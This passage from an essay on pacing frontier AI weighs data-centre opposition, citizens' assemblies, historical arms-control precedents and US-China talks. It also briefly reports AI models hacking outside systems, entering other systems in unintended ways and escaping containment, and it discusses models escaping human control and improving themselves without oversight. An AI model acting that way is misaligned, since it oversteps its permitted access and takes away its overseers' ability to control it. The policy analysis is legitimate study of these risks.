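The totals exaggerate the effect on AI. Most of the first $64 billion was only delayed, and a developer who loses in one county can apply in the next. The totals are also small compared with companies' plans. Anthropic's spending commitments for compute alone are about eight times the $98 billion. Residents mostly object to noise, water use and higher electricity prices, so a company can win them over with money or a better site. Trump promised that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities", and said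 that the only reason to oppose data centres was a wish to "end up being backwards and poor".

If enough places refuse data centres, however, opposition could slow AI development without anyone agreeing to a slowdown. Investors seem to think this possible. When technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, one of their worries was that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). But a shortage of compute would hold back hospitals and safety researchers along with everyone else, and companies would probably prioritise the work they thought most valuable, which might well be automating their own research. The slowdown would also apply only to the United States, and could push construction abroad.

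### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what ordinary people would conclude if they had time to study a question. Polls record what people think before they have heard much about a subject, and protests mostly attract those who already feel strongly. To form an assembly, organisers invite people at random and select from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear from experts who disagree with one another, discuss the subject in small groups with trained moderators, and then draft and vote on recommendations.

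Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, when it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends between February and April and wrote messages about how Europe should use and govern AI. They could do little to change the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, because negotiators had settled its text in December 2023.

The panel took about two months, far less time than a legislature takes. At the current rate of progress, AI time horizons would grow by roughly half in two months. The main problem was that nobody with power had to wait for the panel's answer. In Ireland, by contrast, parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, which spent five weekends on the constitution's ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee then had to consider the assembly's recommendations, and 66% of voters approved repeal in 2018.

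An assembly on pacing AI could ask questions that polls leave out, such as how long a delay people would accept and what they would give up for it. It would be harder to run than the Irish one, because members would have to judge technical claims that experts dispute and for which companies hold much of the evidence. An assembly of sixty people also can't make voters care more about the issue, since most will never hear of it. It would help most if a legislature had already decided to act and wanted guidance on how far to go, or political cover for an unpopular choice.

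### Whether incidents move policy more than argument

The Hugging Face breach gives some evidence on whether public concern changes decisions. It led OpenAI to pause part of its frontier work and helped persuade Amodei to propose, in an essay, that companies slow down together. Within three weeks of the essay, senators had sought votes on two bills, the United States had proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of serious incidents, and the White House had reached its accord.

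The wording of that accord reflects earlier incidents. Its clause about models that hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways" came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such cases, four of them from Anthropic. Incident reporting was also one of the main duties in Warner's bill.

Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Work continued despite the warnings, but the breach led OpenAI to stop some of it within weeks. According to TechSpot, the company paused training of its most powerful models in late September after another model escaped containment. An intrusion that another company has found on its own servers is much harder for executives to dispute than a prediction.

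The public seems to have reacted less than the officials did. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and 64% did in late September, after all these incidents. The two polls used different questions, so comparing them could miss a modest change, but there was no surge of alarm. Perhaps most people hadn't heard of the breach, or it confirmed what they already believed. The breach probably influenced policy by worrying executives, legislators and officials, who follow such news closely.

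Arguments still determined how people responded to the incident. Trump and Warner proposed opposite remedies for the same events, and each had already favoured some form of his remedy. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis opens a brief "window" for proposals already worked out. Amodei could publish a detailed plan within weeks of the breach because people had spent years debating evaluators, audits and pauses. Without those debates, the breach might have led only to a few hearings.

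Governments sometimes act before harm occurs. The administration began restricting model releases in April after Anthropic disclosed what its unreleased Mythos model could do, although no one had used it in an attack. A convincing demonstration had much the same effect as an incident. Researchers who want a slowdown may therefore achieve more by showing officials a dangerous capability in a controlled test than by publishing another open letter.

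Relying on incidents to prompt action is risky because their severity is a matter of luck. An incident that harms one company and is contained there may lead to a voluntary accord, while a much worse one could lead to a hasty law. Schatz told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI-related catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the session after the vote. That might be a reasonable way to handle a cyberattack, since people can usually repair the damage, but a poor way to handle a model that permanently escaped human control.

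## What earlier technologies show about warnings and agreements

The Hugging Face breach was only months old in December 2026, too recent to know whether the alarm it caused would lead to lasting restraint. Earlier technologies have a longer record. Supporters of a slowdown tend to cite the treaty that protected the ozone layer, while opponents tend to cite the nuclear arms race. Both are fair examples, but they differ in what governments had to give up and in how easily others could detect cheating.

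| Case | First serious warning | Restraint agreed | Time taken | How others could check | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | May 1944 | Never (Baruch Plan failed in December 1946) | – | Inspection and international ownership, both only proposed | No agreement |
| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and underwater | March 1954 | August 1963 | 9 years 5 months | Detection from abroad | Yes, among those who signed |
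| Recombinant DNA | Summer 1971 | July 1974 | 3 years | Colleagues and funders | Yes, until safety rules replaced it |
| Biological weapons | 1925 | April 1972 | 47 years | No inspections | No, the Soviet Union cheated for years |
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | June 1974 | September 1987 | 13 years 3 months | National reports and air measurements | Yes, with some cheating |
| Human reproductive cloning | February 1997 | January 1998 (Europe only) | 11 months | National law | No confirmed birth |
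| Heritable genome editing | March 2015 | December 2015 (scientists' statement) | 9 months | National law and colleagues | Broken within three years |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. The biological weapons treaty took 47 years if the count begins when Poland proposed adding these weapons to a ban on poison gas, but only five if it begins with a petition that some 5,000 American scientists sent to President Johnson in 1967. Either way, the treaties that bound both the United States and the Soviet Union took much longer than the voluntary agreements among scientists.

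### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill in May 1944, and Franklin Roosevelt in August, that a nuclear arms race would follow the war. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how international control went from a radical idea to official American policy within two years. In March 1946, a group of experts that included Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They didn't think inspecting nationally run plants would be enough.

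Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Violators would face swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the delegates, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union would have to accept a survey of its raw materials at the start. Five days later Andrei Gromyko made the opposite proposal, under which everyone would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

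Each government was asking the other to take the first big risk. In December the UN commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption.

A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's personal papers. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the Americans were also negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

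Experts noticed the danger of the atomic bomb before it existed, and they worked out a detailed remedy within a year of Hiroshima. The remedy failed because two governments that distrusted each other would not give up a weapon that each thought it needed, not because debate was slow.

### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb about 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat. Higuchi recounts in *Political Fallout* that Japanese authorities began checking tuna for radioactivity to reassure people, but found more contaminated fish and started a national panic. Campaigns against nuclear testing spread to many countries.

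The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. This voluntary pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests the same month. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that more than 200 weapons were tested in 1961 and 1962.

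The negotiators had got stuck on how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 Kennedy would consider as few as five or six visits a year, and Khrushchev had offered two or three, so the two sides were close. But Khrushchev disliked the whole idea. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

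Negotiators reached agreement on a nuclear test ban by leaving out underground tests. Countries could detect each other's explosions in the air, in space and underwater without on-site inspections, and once the talks had narrowed to these, the negotiators needed only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty's members complied with it. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but no country that acquired nuclear weapons later has tested them there.

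The signatories of the Limited Test Ban Treaty gave up little military power. Kimball and Boese explain in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. They add that the treaty removed the most visible part of the arms race, and that public pressure for a complete ban then faded. Governments didn't finish negotiating one until 1996, and it has never come into force.

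Historians disagree about how much the public mattered. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, credits the campaigners with much of the pressure behind the 1958 pause. He also describes how one of them, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and suggested the speech that restarted the talks. Burr and Montford give more space to Kennedy's fear that China would get the bomb. Higuchi argues that the public's loss of trust and new techniques for testing underground together made the treaty possible. Higuchi's account seems the most convincing, because campaigners had been demanding a ban for years before underground testing gave governments an acceptable substitute.

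The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, brought inspectors into many countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as one of the best precedents for enforceable rules on AI. The treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, since Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. However, it let the five countries that already had the bomb build more, so it is a better precedent for keeping newcomers out than for slowing the leaders down.

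### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to join DNA from a monkey tumour virus to other genetic material. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. At a summer school in Sicily that year, about 80 people discussed the hazards until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Berg put off the part of his research that worried Pollack.

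On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments. Time's *Doomsday* reported that these included work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. Many scientists objected to the voluntary pause, usually called a moratorium, but everyone observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under strict safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976.

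The scientists paused some of their experiments for several months. The institutes funded most of the research in the United States and could stop paying anyone who broke the rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Some scientists thought the precautions weren't worth the delay. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at an earlier meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow cancer research and that anyone who believed in its mission should accept some risk. People who oppose slowing AI make much the same argument today, that a slowdown would delay new medicines.

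The feared hazards never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Nobody could have been sure of this outcome in 1974, and the warning did little harm, though an opponent of slowing AI could call it a false alarm.

Berg doubted that the method would work for later controversies, partly because economic interests had become much stronger. The timing in his own field supports his view. Genentech, the first company to build a business on recombinant DNA, was founded in April 1976, after the pause had ended. AI companies, by contrast, had billions of dollars in revenue before anyone seriously proposed that they slow down together.

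### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American programme for offensive biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson of Harvard had pressed for this, but Nixon also had little to lose. Germs were unreliable on a battlefield and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States, which already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons.

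The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

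The Soviet Union cheated even though the United States had disarmed first. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. If one country paused AI research to show that it was serious, as some propose, a rival that couldn't check might also take the pause for a trick.

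### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most sprays containing CFCs. Progress then slowed until May 1985, when British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica.

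Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries comply, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't easily profit by refusing to join.

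The Montreal Protocol's costs and benefits were unusually favourable for the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country joined, the estimated benefits were over $1.3 trillion. The United States therefore did better by acting whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

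It helped that companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, though these still required research. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back that research in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and revived it once rules seemed to be coming. Public concern can thus make restraint easier by convincing companies that they will need an alternative.

Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned type were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. The cheating lasted several years, but scientists detected it without help from a defector.

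### Cloning and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within 11 months the Council of Europe had opened a binding protocol against cloning human beings for its members to sign. At the United Nations almost every government opposed cloning babies, but some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. The dispute lasted until 2005 and produced only a non-binding declaration. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. Few people wanted one, and the method rarely worked. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

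Heritable genome editing alters an embryo's DNA in a way that future generations inherit. In March 2015 scientists called for restraint, and that December the organisers of an international summit said that using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until the technique was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans. Some had tried to talk him out of it, but none had alerted the public.

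A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later added a ban to its criminal code. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, some with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. The norm therefore survived, but in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

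### How much public concern achieved

Public concern was strong in several of these cases, including the Baruch Plan, so it can't explain by itself why some agreements succeeded. It seems to have mattered most by influencing which part of a problem governments dealt with. People were afraid of fallout in their children's milk, and governments stopped the fallout while continuing to build bombs. American shoppers could give up spray cans more easily than refrigerators, and Congress and regulators dealt with spray cans first.

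The size of the sacrifice explains more. Nixon gave up weapons he didn't need, Kennedy and Khrushchev moved their tests underground, and CFC producers could sell something else. Individual leaders also mattered. Eisenhower, too, had wanted to stop testing but was reluctant to overrule his officials. Still, leaders probably find it easier to be bold when the sacrifice is small.

The ability to detect violations had more effect on whether an agreement lasted. The Soviet Union signed the test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention within nine years of each other. Outsiders could check compliance only with the test ban, which the Soviet Union kept while secretly violating the convention. The comparison is imperfect because the test ban let Soviet scientists continue testing underground, while the convention offered no similar legal alternative. But the secrecy of Biopreparat suggests that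 Soviet leaders expected consequences if they were caught.

Detection can become easier as technology improves. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, describes how satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling eventually eased the dispute over inspectors by letting governments watch from a distance. The improvement came too late for Kennedy and Khrushchev, which is a reason to develop ways of checking compliance before negotiations on AI begin.

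### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

Famous treaties are a small part of the record. AI Impacts, a research group, looks for cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares three:

- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for perhaps a thousandth of that cost. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented most experiments.
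- Many countries have blocked nuclear power or made it very expensive. Safety oversight multiplied the cost of building a plant in the United States by about ten.
- Researchers could have tested Covid vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers. This might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier, but ethics boards and medical norms stood in the way.

Social norms were powerful in all three cases, especially when regulators could enforce them. Restricting use also slowed development, because engineers learn to build things cheaply by building many of them. The people who approved or rejected projects had reason to be cautious, since the public would blame them for a disaster but wouldn't thank them for a benefit.

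These examples show that societies can hold back valuable technologies, sometimes unwisely. The AI Impacts writer thinks support for current nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken", and a month's delay to a vaccine led to many thousands of deaths. Norms can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

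AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work. This method can show that restraint happens but not how often. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more study. Restraint would be normal if there were 200 tempting technologies in all, but rare if there were 10,000.

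Some of these cases may not be restraint. A vaccine maker couldn't have captured most of the value of ending the pandemic early, so perhaps it wasn't very tempted. A government that seems to have given up a weapon may be making it in secret, as the Soviet Union did. People also overlook real restraint. They remember the atomic bomb, but few have heard of the weapons that governments considered and dropped. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas argues that societies delayed, abandoned or never built technologies that many people had seen as inevitable.

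### What AI has in common with these cases

| Technology | Who could build it | Military value | Commercial value | Visibility | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | One state, with others trying | Very high | Uncertain | Large plants, but hidden in closed countries | Fast |
| Open-air nuclear tests, 1963 | Four states | High, but underground tests could replace them | None | Very high | Moderate |
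| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Many university laboratories | Uncertain | Small at first | Low to outsiders | Fast |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Many states | Low for nuclear powers | None | Very low | Slow |
| CFCs, 1987 | A few large companies and some smaller ones | Low | High, but replaceable | High | Slow |
| Cloning and embryo editing | Many skilled laboratories | None | Small | Low until a birth | Fast for editing |
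| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | High | Very high | High for data centres, low for the work inside them | Very fast |

Frontier AI has few large producers, as CFCs did. Like atomic energy, it has military value and needs big installations. As with biological weapons, people can do dangerous work on it inside a building that looks ordinary from outside. It also changes faster than any of the others. Countries took more than nine years to agree on the test ban, while the time horizons of AI models now double within months.

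This table supports a strong argument that a slowdown would fail. In every success, the parties gave up something they could replace or hardly wanted, or they only had to postpone it briefly. AI is very valuable to companies and armies, and no other product could replace it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. They also point out that everyone had seen at Hiroshima what the bomb could do, while the worst dangers of AI are still theoretical.

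AI may also leave less room for failure. He Jiankui broke a norm and altered the lives of three children. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case rules as effective as those for nuclear power wouldn't be enough.

The best reply is that a slowdown would not require anyone to give up AI. It would restrict a narrower activity, such as letting AI models build their successors without human oversight. Customers could keep buying and using other models, much as armies kept their bombs after the 1963 test ban. Anyone who broke the agreement would also need time to turn the resulting progress into something dangerous, so a slowdown could survive an occasional violation if others noticed quickly. And if governments might lose control of their own AI systems, they have a selfish reason for restraint that Truman and Stalin lacked with the bomb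 in 1946.

This reply is persuasive only if the restricted activity is both narrow and important. Automated AI research may be the most valuable use of AI for the companies, so they could resent losing it more than the generals resented losing open-air tests. A narrow rule can also push dangerous work out of sight. Under the test ban, governments stopped the explosions that frightened people but developed new weapons underground, where the public paid less attention. A rule that covered only the release of AI models could do the same with the most dangerous AI work.

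## Whether Washington and Beijing could agree

A rule against AI models building their successors without human oversight would achieve little if only one of the two leading countries kept it. By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but neither had offered to slow down.

### How Chinese officials answered Amodei

Amodei's September essay combined a plan for slowing AI with measures against China. He asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He believed these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial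 interests* (2026). He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo was objecting to American hostility, which leaves open whether China might slow down on other terms.

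The best-known remark by China's commerce ministry was probably a response to accusations about distillation, not to the proposed slowdown. According to Stan, the ministry was replying to Amodei's essay when it called his proposals further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But the ministry had used nearly the same words on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay, in answer to American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies use on Chinese models too. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, and offered talks on equal terms. In the longer Chinese text that Xinhua carried,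 it also acknowledged that new risks keep emerging as the models develop.

The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" and arguing that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the analyst Zhang Xiaorong accuses the leading American companies of trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The newspaper's evidence is that those companies weren't slowing down themselves. Anthropic had recently agreed to buy $35 billion of computing power from one supplier and $45 billion from another, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

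Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, predicted that no company would slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic each later delayed a model for some weeks, so the prediction was wrong, though not by much.

The accusation about American dominance is harder to dismiss, because Amodei openly wants the American lead to grow. If it did, Chinese officials would be agreeing to restraint from a weaker position than they hold now. The Baruch Plan had a similar flaw. Still, Chinese companies would benefit from unrestricted access to chips, so the Global Times also has a national interest to defend.

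### "Development is paramount"

Gao Wen gave the clearest Chinese rejection of a slowdown on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China shouldn't hinder AI development "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

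*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but he also wanted companies to be required to report incidents. He compared AI to civil aviation, where innovation continues under strict safety rules. The comparison supports more regulation than Gong may have intended, since airliners need certification before sale.

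Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, pointed out a problem with Gao's approach. A company may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A rule that applied only to dangerous systems could therefore take effect too late. Westover makes the same argument for limiting AI research now.

Some Chinese scientists have supported firmer limits. In March 2024 Xue, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin met Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in Beijing. They agreed on a set of red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed more than two years later. The three Chinese scientists also co-wrote a paper in *Science* in May 2024, which said governments should be ready to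 halt the development of models with worrying capabilities. None of them speaks for the Chinese government, but any negotiators would have a text that respected scientists from both countries have already endorsed.

The Chinese government regulates AI more strictly than the United States does in some respects. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security review before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. One purpose of these reviews is censorship, so they differ substantially from tests of whether people could lose control of a model. They also exempt models that a company uses only for its own research. But Chinese officials can already hold up a release, a power Congress has not yet given any American agency. China has no comprehensive AI law, though its government said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

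Abroad, China presents itself as a defender of every country's right to develop AI. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulation. In July 2026 he called for AI to help all countries promote shared prosperity, according to Li's *Hong Kong can serve as a 'launch pad' for AI firms* (2026). A moratorium would fit badly with this message, because many poorer countries would see it as an attempt by the leading AI countries to stop them from catching up. A narrow rule about self-improvement would fit better, because those countries could still use existing models.

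### What the two presidents put in writing

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, each government published its own account. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. Under that item, the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

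The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), listed the same two commitments but called AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

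It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who had handled the earlier talks, don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to Kanchwala. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong said the two governments still needed to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report. Without those definitions, a channel depends on each government's willingness to report its own accidents voluntarily.

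Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump mentioned super intelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy, but he also opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi wants the United Nations to lead, so the two leaders disagree about where rules should be made as well as what they should contain.

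In a television interview the next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first promise would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the second might not.

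Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their published accounts. The lack of a written agreement this time suggests that the presidents discussed the idea but did not settle on a text.

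| Commitment | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments' September accounts | Agenda, and whether the November exchange happened |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September accounts | What counts as an incident |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi's remarks in the Chinese account, November | What control would require |
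| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | Which decisions, and whether China agrees |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, reported by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) | Everything else |

Both governments could keep every promise in the table and still develop AI as fast as they liked. The dialogue could still help modestly by letting each government find out how worried the other really is. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

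### Export controls as a lead and as a grievance

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to Bessent, the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

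Supporters think the controls make a slowdown safer. If Chinese companies are a year behind, American companies can spend some of that year on safety and still stay ahead, whereas any American delay would put China ahead if the two were level. Bessent also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

Chinese officials draw the opposite conclusion. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that if the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, the obvious question for Beijing is "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst quoted by People's Daily Online, thought Amodei contradicted himself by seeking both cooperation and restrictions.

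The United States can restrict technology exports to China while negotiating a slowdown with it, at least for a while. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the negotiations for the 1963 test ban. But Amodei also wants to use the next few years to widen the American lead in AI, which gives Chinese negotiators a reason to suspect that the United States would delay an agreement until it had less need for one.

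#### The argument for a trade

The United States could offer to relax its export controls on chips in return for limits on AI that inspectors could check. Chips are among the few things it can offer that China can't easily get elsewhere. A trade truce in late 2025 is a partial precedent. Under it, the two governments suspended some export restrictions on technology and rare-earth minerals, so they are willing to bargain over such rules.

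A smaller gap between the two countries might make restraint easier. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a moratorium is harder to sustain when one state is ahead, because the trailing state has more to gain from sprinting. The United States could also sell the chips in batches, only to data centres that allowed inspections, and stop if China broke the agreement.

#### The argument against it

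Chips are hard to take back, so China could accept a large shipment, keep its promise for six months and then use the chips to race. By then the United States would have given up part of its lead. If the agreement collapsed, the race would be closer than before, and *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that a close race leaves the leader less able to take precautions.

China may also not want what the United States is offering. Bessent said Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, although he thought theirs were probably many years behind. To interest China, the United States might therefore have to offer newer chips or the machines that make them, which would be much riskier to sell.

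Whether the United States should relax its chip controls depends on what it would get in return. Relaxing them for another dialogue would give up something valuable for very little. A small, reversible sale in exchange for inspectors inside Chinese data centres could be worth the risk, because inspection would make larger bargains possible later. The Trump administration has so far added new chip restrictions instead, which analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed among the main threats to the truce between the two countries.

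### How much room the American lead gives

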